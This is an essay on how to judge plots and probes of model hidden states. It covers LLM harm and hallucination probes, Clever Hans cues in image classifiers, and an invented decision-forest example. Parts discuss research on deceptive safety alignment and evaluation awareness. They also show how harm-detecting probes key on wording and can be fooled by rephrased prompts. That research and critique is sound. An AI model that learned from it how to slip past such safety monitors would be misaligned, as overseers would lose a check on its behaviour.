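*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) includes t-SNE plots of the output of one attention head at every layer. Harmful and safe prompts formed separate groups at every layer, while right and wrong answers to common-sense questions were much harder to tell apart. Probes detected harm with nearly 100% accuracy in all layers, but their accuracy in classifying answers as right or wrong was about chance level in the first 11 layers and only somewhat above 60% later. Hu and colleagues suspect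 that the models pick up superficial markers of harm early on and refuse without deeper reasoning.

The contrast may have more to do with the data. The safe prompts came from Natural Questions and the harmful ones from other collections, so any difference in length, punctuation or phrasing could separate the two groups in the plot. The right and wrong answers all came from CommonsenseQA and followed the same introductory phrase, so little except the answer itself could separate them. The model may plausibly rely on shortcuts, but the plots do not show whether these guide its refusals or only distinguish the data sets.

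*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 models and interpreted clusters of the texts as semantic structure. The clusters came from the topic model BERTopic, which groups texts using a separate encoder (a model that turns text into lists of numbers), not the hidden states of the models that wrote them. Texts about malware and texts about forged documents use different words, so most encoders would probably place them apart whichever model wrote them. The clusters can show which subjects the texts cover, but not how the 23 models represent harm. Ma and colleagues warn that a different encoder could also change their rankings of the models.

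*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses PCA to plot the hidden states of 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts, both just before the model starts to reason in writing and just before it gives its final answer. The groups were farther apart just before the final answer, which the paper offers as a possible explanation for unsafe reasoning. But by then the hidden state can draw on the model's written reasoning, so the wider gap may reflect that text.

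*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) uses the distance between the two clusters to measure how robust a model's safety training is, citing earlier work in which the two were correlated. But *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that three models without any safety training separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as their trained versions, with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 against 0.946 to 0.976. A clear gap is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to refuse.

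Conclusions like these combine three claims that need different evidence:

- **The groups are separable.** A boundary in the space of hidden states divides the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.
- **The information is present.** The hidden states differ because the prompts differ in harm, and not only in wording, length or source.
- **The model uses the information.** Its answers would change if that part of the hidden state changed.

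### Separable on the plane and in the full space

A plot is direct evidence only about whether the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts are separable, and the strength of that evidence depends on the projection. PCA is a linear projection that only discards directions, so two dots are never farther apart on the plot than the hidden states are in the full space. A gap on a PCA plot is therefore a real gap in the data, whereas t-SNE can show a wide gap even when points in different groups are hardly farther apart than points in the same group.

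PCA is more likely to hide a gap. Suppose prompts vary with a standard deviation of 10 in each of two directions, one reflecting length and the other topic. In a third direction, the means of the harmful and harmless groups are 6 apart, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. A straight cut halfway between the means classifies 99.9% of the prompts correctly. But the variance in the third direction is only 1 + 3² = 10, compared with 100 in each of the others, so a two-dimensional PCA plot leaves it out and the groups overlap completely.

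A few unusually large values in the hidden states can also dominate the plot. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared the direction from safe to unsafe prompts in related models. Without rescaling, the similarity within one model family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, depending on which prompts the test left out. PCA on unscaled hidden states can have the same problem, because large values usually have large variances.

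*Skin-Deep* (2026) shows how to support a PCA plot with further tests. It found directions that separated harmful from benign prompts in one part of the data, then checked that they also separated the prompts in the rest. It also tested the distances in the full space and repeated the PCA after rescaling all hidden states to the same length. The separation held each time, so the claim that harmful and benign prompts have separable hidden states is secure for the models tested.

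Testing on new prompts is essential for probes because, with more dimensions than training points, a straight boundary can usually separate any two groups of those points, even if their labels are random. In a random-label control, the analyst shuffles the labels, retrains the probe and tests it on new prompts, where its AUROC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays high, the test is faulty, for example because the same prompts appear in both the training and test sets. For a PCA or t-SNE plot, shuffling the labels only recolours the dots, which shows how much the colours would cluster by chance.

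Projecting hidden states onto random directions is a different control, and it can look more convincing than it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for six models and got AUROCs close to 0.5 at every layer. The average had to be close to 0.5, because every direction is as likely as its opposite and their AUROCs add up to 1. The narrow spread of the results is more informative, because it shows that an arbitrary direction does not separate the classes. However, the spread would be just as narrow if the direction that does separate them reflected writing style.

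### A separation ratio that peaks before the first block

Some researchers measure separation without a probe. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, studied true and false answers in three models, stored at reduced numerical precision to save memory. The separation ratio at layer $l$ is

$$R_l = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{true}}^{l} - \mu_{\text{false}}^{l} \rVert}{s^{l}}$$

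where each $\mu$ is a centroid, the average hidden state of one group, and $s^l$ is the average spread within the groups. The study also made PCA and t-SNE plots at the layer with the highest ratio.

For Llama on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, the ratio rose through the early layers and levelled off at the layers where the probes did best. But in six of the twelve combinations of model and data set, it was highest at block 0, before any layer had processed the text, and the groups overlapped heavily on those plots. Aiersilan attributes these peaks to word identity, since a token's state at block 0 depends only on which token it is. One of the six is Mistral on TruthfulQA, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement elsewhere that the ratio for this combination rises steadily through the early blocks.

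An invented example shows how word identity can produce a high ratio. It has 200 true and 200 false statements, which all end with the same token except for four false ones that share a different ending. At block 0 the only two possible states are a distance $D$ apart, and the centroids are $0.02D$ apart. If spread means the average distance from a group's own centroid, it is 0 for the true statements and $0.0392D$ for the false ones, or $0.0196D$ on average. The ratio of centroid distance to average spread is therefore about 1.02, although the best classifier based on the endings gets only 204 of the 400 statements right.

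Two groups can also be easy to separate even when their centroids are close together relative to their spread. Suppose the centroids are 6 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. Members are then about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ from their own centroid, so the ratio of the distance between centroids to this spread is only 0.09, but a linear classifier could be 99.9% accurate.

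*Hallucination Basins* (2026) uses a related formula, the Fisher separation ratio:

$$\rho^{l} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{fact}}^{l} - \mu_{\text{hall}}^{l} \rVert^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{fact}}^{l}) + \text{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{hall}}^{l})}$$

The denominator adds up the variances of both groups in all dimensions. The paper describes high values as a sign that a straight boundary can separate the groups, but this version also ranks the two examples in the wrong order:

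| Example | Accuracy of the best cut | Separation ratio | Fisher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four false statements have a different ending | 51% | 1.02 | 0.020 |
| Centroids 6 apart in 4,096 dimensions | 99.9% | 0.09 | 0.004 |

Both ratios compare the distance between the centroids with the spread in every dimension, whereas a probe can use the one direction that matters.

Aiersilan's probes did much better than guessing on new items, with AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 at their best layers. The perfect scores came from a synthetic data set of 400 items based on only 78 facts. Unless each fact appeared in several versions, many statements must have been repeated, and some may have been in both the training and test sets. This problem does not affect the TruthfulQA scores, which ranged from 0.904 to 0.925.

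Aiersilan takes a t-SNE plot of Qwen's hidden states as confirmation that the separation is real and not produced by the classifier. The plot is some evidence for this, because t-SNE did not use the labels. But it shows hidden states from the layer where a probe had worked best, and it does not show whether the groups differ in truth or in another property of the answers. The answers came from the benchmarks, so the separation concerns text given to the model, not errors that it made itself.

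*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) interprets partial clustering on PCA and t-SNE plots as a sign that hallucination is more than a difference in the output text. The plots cannot establish this, because the model computes its hidden states from text, so differences in wording affect those states.

### Harmless prompts in a malicious form

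To test whether separation reflects harm rather than form, researchers need prompts in which the two vary independently. Wang and colleagues created such prompts after finding that probes failed on data unlike their training data. They tested seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

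On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were 98.8% to 100% accurate. Among harmful prompts from other collections, they detected at most 30.5% in HarmBench and 43.4% in AdvBench, and in some cases almost none. In a separate comparison on collections seen in training, a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate. The probes could therefore have achieved their high scores from the wording alone.

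For the main control, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with harmless content while keeping their grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and on harmless prompts from Alpaca, then tested them on both versions. The correct label is "malicious" for an original prompt and "benign" for a cleaned one. Each cell gives the accuracy on original and then on cleaned prompts:

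| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench | MaliciousInstruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.0% → 24.4% | 98.6% → 24.5% | 99.6% → 11.0% | 98.6% → 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.5% → 20.6% | 99.3% → 21.0% | 100% → 17.0% | 98.6% → 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5% → 26.4% | 99.5% → 36.5% | 100% → 22.0% | 98.6% → 9.0% |

The Llama probe labelled 79.4% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts as malicious, although they were harmless. The results were similar when Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions, replaced Alpaca. Accuracy fell by 63 to 91 percentage points across all 24 combinations.

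In the PCA plots of all three models, a prompt's position reflected its form more than its harmfulness. The cleaned prompts clustered with the malicious ones, and prompts from other collections formed their own clusters.

When GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them as benign. The content was harmless before and after, so the new wording changed the labels. Fixing odd phrases such as "make a bread" may have contributed, along with changing the style of the instructions. Alarming words also affected the labels. The probes labelled 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest as malicious. XSTest includes questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

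The control is strong evidence about what these probes learned, but weaker evidence about what the hidden states contain. Harm and form distinguished the groups equally well in the training data, so the probes could separate them without relying on harm. An overlap on a PCA plot also doesn't show that the full hidden states are alike. A malicious prompt and its cleaned version share most of their words, so the difference between them may lie in a direction that PCA discards.

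When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of them correctly, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the models understand harm. But this test used original prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, which the models may have been able to classify by form alone. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have been a better test.

### A probe that had to look beyond alarming words

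Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts were written to share alarming words, and tested them on types of prompt absent from their training data. In four models, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best classifier that used only the text reached 0.728. The hidden states therefore contained information about whether a prompt was safe that simple text features did not capture.

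The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, a collection by other researchers. There the probes reached 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged the following shares of prompts as unsafe:

| Type of prompt | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Toxic | 59–81% |
| Benign but alarming | 29–42% |
| Ordinary instructions from Alpaca | 0–3% |

The middle row shows that the probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. They would look like fairly good detectors of harm if they were tested only on toxic prompts and ordinary instructions. The choice of harmless prompts can change a plot in the same way, because ordinary instructions differ from toxic prompts in many ways besides harm.

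Recolouring a plot by another property can reveal that the clusters follow that property instead of the intended label. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) shows the same t-SNE maps of messages twice, coloured once by whether each message is hateful and once by the group it is about. For one of the three training methods, the clusters followed the target groups, with hateful and non-hateful messages mixed inside them.

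### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network is a null model for the claim that a model has learned to represent something. It has the same architecture as the trained model but random weights, so any separation in its hidden states comes from the input and the architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

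Its researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the hidden states of BERT, an older language model. They then repeated this with 100 randomly initialised copies. If $B$ is the number of random networks, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If 7 of 100 random networks matched the trained one, for example, the p-value would be 8/101 ≈ 0.08. Every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. In a second test, on parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

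A probe can detect sentiment in a random network because the network still gives each word its own list of numbers, and averaging these lists over a sentence preserves some information about which words it contains. The probe can then learn that "wonderful" is a good sign and "boring" a bad one. The trained network may still contain information about sentiment, but this test could not show that training had put it there.

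Plots of harmful prompts probably have the same weakness. Classifiers given only word counts did very well on most of the data sets used by Wang and colleagues, and probes on the first layer were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data. An untrained network might therefore separate the prompts too. Comparing against one would be more informative on XSTest, where individual words reveal less about whether a prompt is harmful.

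Versions of a model saved during training can show when a separation develops. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined such versions of Pythia-6.9B and found that a probe's ability to tell whether the preceding text was true rose steadily as the model trained. This is better evidence of learning than a plot of the finished model, though the probe could still be using a feature that only correlates with truth.

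Tests with random labels or random weights would not have exposed the problem that Wang and colleagues found. Shuffling the labels removes their link with form as well as with harm, and a trained network may represent form better than an untrained one. Distinguishing harm from form requires prompts that vary the two separately.

### Changing the hidden states

Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention. One method, called steering, adds a chosen direction to the hidden state while the model is running and checks whether its answers change. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), probes on Qwen 2.5 7B distinguished hazardous from benign cases with AUROCs of 0.954 to 0.982 at every layer. Even so, the model missed 79 hazards and recognised 65. The researchers then steered it along a direction that separated the recognised hazards from the missed ones:

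| Direction | Strength | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Random | 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Chosen | 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | 15 |

At normal strength, the chosen direction did no better than a random one. The gain at ten times that strength suggests that the direction can influence the answers, but the proper comparison would be a random direction at the same strength. The chosen direction was also about 60 degrees from the one that best separated hazardous from benign cases, so the experiment tested that second direction only indirectly.

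Hu and colleagues intervened by switching off attention heads. In the first 11 layers, they selected the 10% of heads whose probes best distinguished right from wrong answers, and set their weights to zero:

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Share of safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.4% → 23.8% | 100% → 99.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.7% → 33.4% | 99.6% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3% → 32.8% | 97.0% → 98.2% |

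They concluded that refusals do not depend on reasoning. The experiment partly supports this, but a damaged model that writes nonsense would also count as safe. It is also unclear how special the selected heads were, because probes in those layers performed close to chance. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads would help settle that.

The experiment does not test whether the models use the separation in the t-SNE plots, because the researchers selected heads for the reasoning task. To test that, they would have to switch off the heads that best separate harmful from safe prompts and count how many harmful requests the model still refuses.

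Even changing a hidden state to see whether the model's answer changes could mislead. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, another part of a network can take over when one part stops working, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the original part was unused. An intervention can also activate a pathway that the network does not normally use. A changed answer is most convincing when the intervention keeps the hidden state within its usual range and a random change of the same size has much less effect.

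Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by changing the prompt, just as they can change the picture when studying image classifiers. An analyst could give a model the original and cleaned prompts and count its refusals. If it refused both equally often, its decisions would depend on form. If it refused only the originals, it would be responding to the change in content, even if the two sets of dots overlapped closely on a PCA plot.

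## Clusters of explanations that were confirmed by changing the images

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) clustered explanations of a classifier's predictions, then edited pictures to test what the clusters suggested. One classifier recognised many pictures of horses by a source tag, a small copyright notice from an online picture collection.

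Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) named *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. They recount how, in 1907, Hans was found to be reading his examiner's body language. Researchers now use his name for classifiers that give the right answer for the wrong reason.

### Two classifiers with almost the same score

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One used Fisher vectors, which summarise small patterns across the whole picture and within fixed parts of it, such as quarters. The other was a neural network already trained on a much larger collection.

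In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had measured how well the same two classifiers ranked horse pictures above the others. The Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.45% and the neural network 81.60%, so one could not tell from the scores that the two worked differently.

### From heatmaps to clusters

The method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), starts with a heatmap for each picture, which shows how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's score for "horse". Layer-wise relevance propagation computes the heatmap by working backwards from the score. At each step, a unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

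$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same at each step, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the score.

The researchers then shrank each heatmap to a grid of 20 × 20 cells and linked it to its nearest neighbours, the heatmaps most similar to it. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. Spectral clustering uses the table $L = D - W$, where $W$ holds the links and $D$ holds each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. If we give every heatmap a number $x_i$, then

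$$x^T L x = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

This sum is zero only if linked heatmaps have the same number. If there are two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, so $L$ has two eigenvalues equal to zero. In general, $L$ has one zero eigenvalue for each separate group.

Real groups usually have a few links between them, which makes some of these eigenvalues slightly larger than zero. The researchers therefore looked for an eigengap, a sudden jump between one eigenvalue and the next. Six items are enough to show the idea:

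| Links among six items | Eigenvalues | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate triangles | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | after the second |
| Two triangles joined by one link | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | after the second |
| Every item linked to every other | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | after the first |

A gap after the first eigenvalue means that there is only one cluster, so the method, unlike NMF, can show that the data do not divide into groups. However, no fixed threshold defines a gap, and the gap disappears when groups overlap heavily.

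The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth. For the neural network's heatmaps of the same photographs, and for the photographs themselves, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue. The Fisher vector classifier's clusters therefore did not simply reflect which photographs looked alike.

Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies in the Fisher vector heatmaps:

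- a horse and rider;
- a source tag in portrait-format pictures;
- hurdles and other signs of a riding competition;
- a source tag in landscape-format pictures.

Two of the clusters concern the same cue, probably because the tag covers different grid cells in the two formats. The number of clusters therefore does not equal the number of cues. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), which applies the method to brain scans, reduces this problem by first fitting all the heatmaps to a standard brain.

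The researchers drew t-SNE maps of the clusters but described this step as "not part of the analysis strictly speaking". The maps agreed well with the clusters, but both came from the same table of links, so the agreement was not independent confirmation. To draw the maps, the researchers converted each link into a short distance and each missing link into the same very long distance.

### Removing the tag and adding it elsewhere

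Fraunhofer HHI, where several of the researchers worked, credits SpRAy with finding the tag. According to the paper's supplement, however, people had already found it by looking at individual heatmaps. In the case of the tag, then, SpRAy showed that it could recover a known cue.

About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, usually at the bottom left. When the researchers edited it out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The same edit left the neural network's prediction almost unchanged, which makes it less likely that the Fisher vector classifier failed because the edit had damaged the picture. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse", which damage to the picture could hardly explain.

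The paper shows these edits on individual pictures and does not give an average effect over all the tagged ones. It also compares the unedited test pictures with and without a tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, while the neural network's results differed little between the two groups. This comparison covers more pictures but is weaker evidence about cause, because the tagged pictures may also differ from the others in other ways.

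### A cue that people had missed

The clustering also led the researchers to discover that the neural network used the padding added to aeroplane pictures, which they had missed when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network's heatmaps for aeroplanes had several large eigengaps, and one small cluster showed high relevance along the top and bottom edges of the pictures. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had extended each picture by copying its border pixels, which usually produced plain blue strips above and below an aeroplane.

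To test this, they made the pictures square in other ways and measured the average change in the "aeroplane" score across all aeroplane pictures in the test set. Every alternative lowered the score. Random noise at the border, the opposite of a plain strip, lowered it most. Sky-blue strips lowered it much less than strips of a random colour did.

They repeated the test on pictures without aeroplanes, where plain strips of a suitable colour raised the "aeroplane" score. The effect was stronger in about 3,800 landscape pictures, which needed strips at the top and bottom, than in about 900 portrait pictures, which needed them at the sides. This matches where the relevance lay in the heatmaps. In aeroplane pictures, most of the relevance lay on the aeroplanes, so the network did not rely mainly on the strips.

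### Why the edits support a claim about the classifier

The clusters suggested that the classifier relied on a specific cue. If it did, certain edits to the images would change its output, and the researchers observed those changes. If the classifier had still recognised the horses without their tags, the explanation would have been wrong for those pictures. A cluster on a t-SNE map cannot be tested this way until someone derives a prediction from it.

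The edits also provide evidence that does not depend on the heatmaps. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that someone can manipulate a model to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions. Bach and colleagues had earlier checked the Fisher vector heatmaps by adding noise to pictures one region at a time. The score fell faster when they started with the regions of highest relevance than when they chose regions at random.

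A classifier can do better on pictures that contain a cue without using that cue. Both classifiers did better on horse pictures with hurdles, but the heatmaps suggest that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles themselves. The neural network seems to have responded to the horse and rider, whom photographers had often caught from the front in mid-jump. The researchers based this explanation on the heatmaps and the success rates. Editing out the hurdles would have tested it as directly as editing out the tag tested their explanation for that cue.

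### Cues that clustering failed to find

The method is still in use, including in another study of brain scans, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), but later results make it look less reliable. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested whether the method could recover cues they already knew about. They trained neural networks on five image datasets, each with an unwanted cue linked to the right answer.

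They made two versions of four of the collections, with 1,000 pictures each. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98% of the pictures of both classes. In the asymmetric version, the cue was almost constant in one class and evenly split in the other. They used the fifth collection, of ovarian follicles, unchanged.

The table shows the networks' accuracy on new pictures from the worst-affected combination of class and cue. A low figure suggests that the network relied heavily on the cue. The last column shows whether clustering the heatmaps gave usable labels for the cue.

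| Task | Unwanted cue | Worst-group accuracy | Usable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | brightness of the background | symmetric 1.8%, asymmetric 12.0% | both versions |
| Smiling or not | strength of a watermark | symmetric 7.3%, asymmetric 1.0% | symmetric only |
| Blond or not | gender | symmetric 38.2%, asymmetric 40.6% | neither version |
| Cancer in tissue | colour cast of each hospital's images | symmetric 9.2%, asymmetric 42.1% | asymmetric only |
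| Stage of a follicle | size of the follicle | 48.1% | yes |

Clustering gave usable labels in five of the nine cases. It failed on the asymmetric smiling pictures, even though the network classified only 1% of the worst-affected group correctly. A lack of clear clusters is therefore poor evidence that a classifier uses no shortcut.

Even some labels that Delzer and Bender considered usable contained many errors. In the symmetric smiling data, 10 non-smiling faces had a strong watermark. The clusters assigned 30 faces to this group, but only 6 belonged there. Such small groups may have made the task unusually hard. The watermark was also harder to detect than the horse tag because it appeared in every picture and varied only in strength.

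Other clusters followed unexpected features. Some tissue pictures grouped by a black bar covering part of the image, and portraits of blond and non-blond people often grouped by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender counted these as failures to find the intended cue. But the networks may also have used the bar or the background, since both were linked to the classes in these small samples. Changing the background of a portrait would show whether the prediction depended on it.

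Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on t-SNE and UMAP maps. They tried many settings and several layers of the network. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results. UMAP also tended to split the largest group into several smaller ones, which an analyst might mistake for separate strategies.

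Other methods look for groups of pictures on which a classifier tends to fail, and their success also depends on the data. *GH-ESD* (2025) compares several of these methods by taking the ten pictures each ranks highest for a hidden group and measuring what share belong to that group. On two popular test collections, one of birds and one of celebrities' faces, the shares ranged from 64% to 100%. On NICO++, a collection with more complex links between objects and backgrounds, they ranged from 19% to 67%.

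### Separating the search from the test

Some recent work first searches for possible cues, then tests whether the classifier uses them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes the 2019 method as early work and checks its own groups partly by altering regions of the images.

*UNMASK* (2026) applies the same division to text. It counts an attribute $A$ as a possible shortcut if knowing it changes the probability of a class $Y$ in the training data:

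$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y)$$

A classifier may use only some of the attributes that meet this condition, so *UNMASK* adds a causal test of the classifier itself.

*All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes two tests that needed no clusters and that show the difference between a cue being in the data and a classifier using it. In one, researchers detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of recordings. This shows that the recordings contain a cue unrelated to speech, perhaps from the recording conditions, but not that a classifier given the full recordings would use it. In the other, covering the lungs in chest X-rays did not affect how well certain models detected COVID-19, which is more direct evidence that those models relied on something outside the lungs.

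### The same test for a cluster of rules

For a cluster of rules, removing the tag corresponds to changing an input so that it no longer meets the conditions the rules share, and adding the tag to a car corresponds to changing another input so that it meets them. In both cases, the analyst must check the forest's final prediction as well as the rules in the cluster.

Suppose that somebody examining the walking forest finds a cluster of rules that predict "stay in" on dry days with winds above 20 km/h. If these rules are important, reducing the wind from 25 to 15 km/h should change the prediction:

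| Dry day | Wind 25 km/h | Wind 15 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | walk | walk |
| 3 °C | stay in | walk |

The change makes a difference only on the cold day. The test thus reveals the interaction between wind and temperature.

Changing the vessel forest's inputs takes more care because its features depend on one another. Lowering a vessel's median speed without changing its lower quartile could produce a combination that no real track can have. The analyst should therefore edit the track and recalculate all nine features, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures rather than the heatmaps.

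A cluster of anchoring rules might require low speed and a short distance from port. The analyst could move the tracks of anchored vessels out to sea without changing their speed or shape, then count how many the forest still classifies as anchored. The analyst could also move other slow vessels closer to port and count how many the forest then classifies as anchored. In both tests, the analyst should record the share of trees that vote for anchoring, because it can fall or rise a long way before the prediction changes.

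Such a move also affects rules outside the cluster. To link the result to the cluster, the analyst could compare segments where the cluster's rules cast many of the votes with segments where they cast few. If the predictions change equally often in both groups, the forest responds to port distance, but the cluster does not identify the cases where port distance matters most.

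## Checks to run before drawing a conclusion

The source-tag test worked because it was possible to see from a cluster of heatmaps how to edit the images, and the edit could have left the predictions unchanged. It is seldom so easy to get an experiment from a rule map or topic model, and running one takes data and time. Checks that need less of both can first show whether the pattern is more than an artifact of the map or topic model.

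### An invented forest and a claim about it

An invented forest of five decision trees is the example throughout. It classifies vessels as anchored or trawling from their speed and distance from port, both scaled from 0 to 1.

| Tree | Rules that predict "anchored" | Rules that predict "trawling" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1: speed ≤ 0.20, port ≤ 0.30 | T1: speed ≤ 0.20, port > 0.30; T6: speed > 0.20 |
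| 2 | A2: speed ≤ 0.24, port ≤ 0.30 | T2: speed ≤ 0.24, port > 0.30; T7: speed > 0.24 |
| 3 | A3: port ≤ 0.08 | T3: port > 0.08 |
| 4 | A4: port ≤ 0.12 | T4: port > 0.12 |
| 5 | A5: port ≤ 0.26 | T5: port > 0.26 |

Suppose A1, A2, T1 and T2 form a separate group on a t-SNE map of the 12 rules. All four require low speed, but A1 and A2 predict anchoring while T1 and T2 predict trawling. The analyst might conclude that the classes mix among rules for slow vessels, and from A1 and A2 that the forest uses low speed close to a port to identify anchored vessels.

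The second conclusion needs a prediction that could fail. If low speed matters, raising the recorded speed of the vessels that the forest classifies as anchored, while leaving their positions unchanged, should change most of those classifications. If fewer than half change, the conclusion is wrong as a general description. The analyst should write down the prediction and this threshold before making more maps, because it is easy to choose a threshold afterwards that suits the result.

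### Comparing the map with the distances

A map can make two kinds of error. It can place rules side by side that are far apart in the table of distances, and it can separate rules that are close in the table. Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues measured both in *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression* (2003). For $N$ rules and neighbourhoods of $k$ rules, the scores are

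$$\text{Trustworthiness} = 1 - \frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)} \sum_i \sum_{j \in U_k(i)} \bigl(r(i,j) - k\bigr)$$

$$\text{Continuity} = 1 - \frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)} \sum_i \sum_{j \in V_k(i)} \bigl(\hat{r}(i,j) - k\bigr)$$

Here $U_k(i)$ contains the false neighbours of rule $i$, which are among its $k$ nearest on the map but not in the table. $V_k(i)$ contains the lost neighbours, which are among its $k$ nearest in the table but not on the map. The rank $r(i,j)$ is the position of rule $j$ when the other rules are ordered by distance from $i$ in the table, and $\hat{r}(i,j)$ is its position when they are ordered by distance from $i$ on the map. A false neighbour that is tenth in the table therefore adds a larger penalty than one that just missed the neighbourhood.

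With $k = 2$, suppose that the invented map gets the neighbours of eight rules right and makes these errors for the other four:

| Rule | Nearest two in the table | Nearest two on the map | Rank of false neighbour in the table | Rank of lost neighbour on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2, A5 | A2, T1 | 4 | 4 |
| A2 | A1, A5 | A1, T2 | 5 | 4 |
| T1 | T2, T5 | T2, A1 | 4 | 4 |
| T2 | T1, T5 | T1, A2 | 5 | 4 |

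The penalties for false neighbours add up to 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 10, and those for lost neighbours add up to 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. Multiplying each sum by 2/(12 × 2 × 17) = 1/204 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a trustworthiness of 0.95 and a continuity of 0.96. A third of the rules have a wrong neighbour despite these high scores, and those errors create the mixed group that the analyst noticed.

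The baseline for these scores is about 0.5, not zero. Kaski and colleagues estimated that random neighbourhoods score about this much, because a randomly chosen item is on average halfway down the distance ranking. Errors can also be large despite a high score when there are many rules. For the 9,939 rules in the vessel forest of Andrienko and colleagues, a trustworthiness of 0.95 at $k = 30$ would mean that the average map neighbour ranked about 495 places beyond the 30th, counting correct neighbours as zero.

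An analyst should report the raw share of neighbours that the map keeps and mark the rules with the worst errors on the map. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization of high dimensional data* (2023) stresses that small neighbourhoods need to be trustworthy because people interpret these when they look at a map. Even a perfect score would only show that the map matches the rule distance, not that nearby rules apply to the same vessels.

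### Do the labels match the clusters?

The analyst can check class mixing without a map, by taking each rule's nearest neighbours from the table and counting how many predict the same class:

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{Nk} \sum_i \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} I(c_i = c_j)$$

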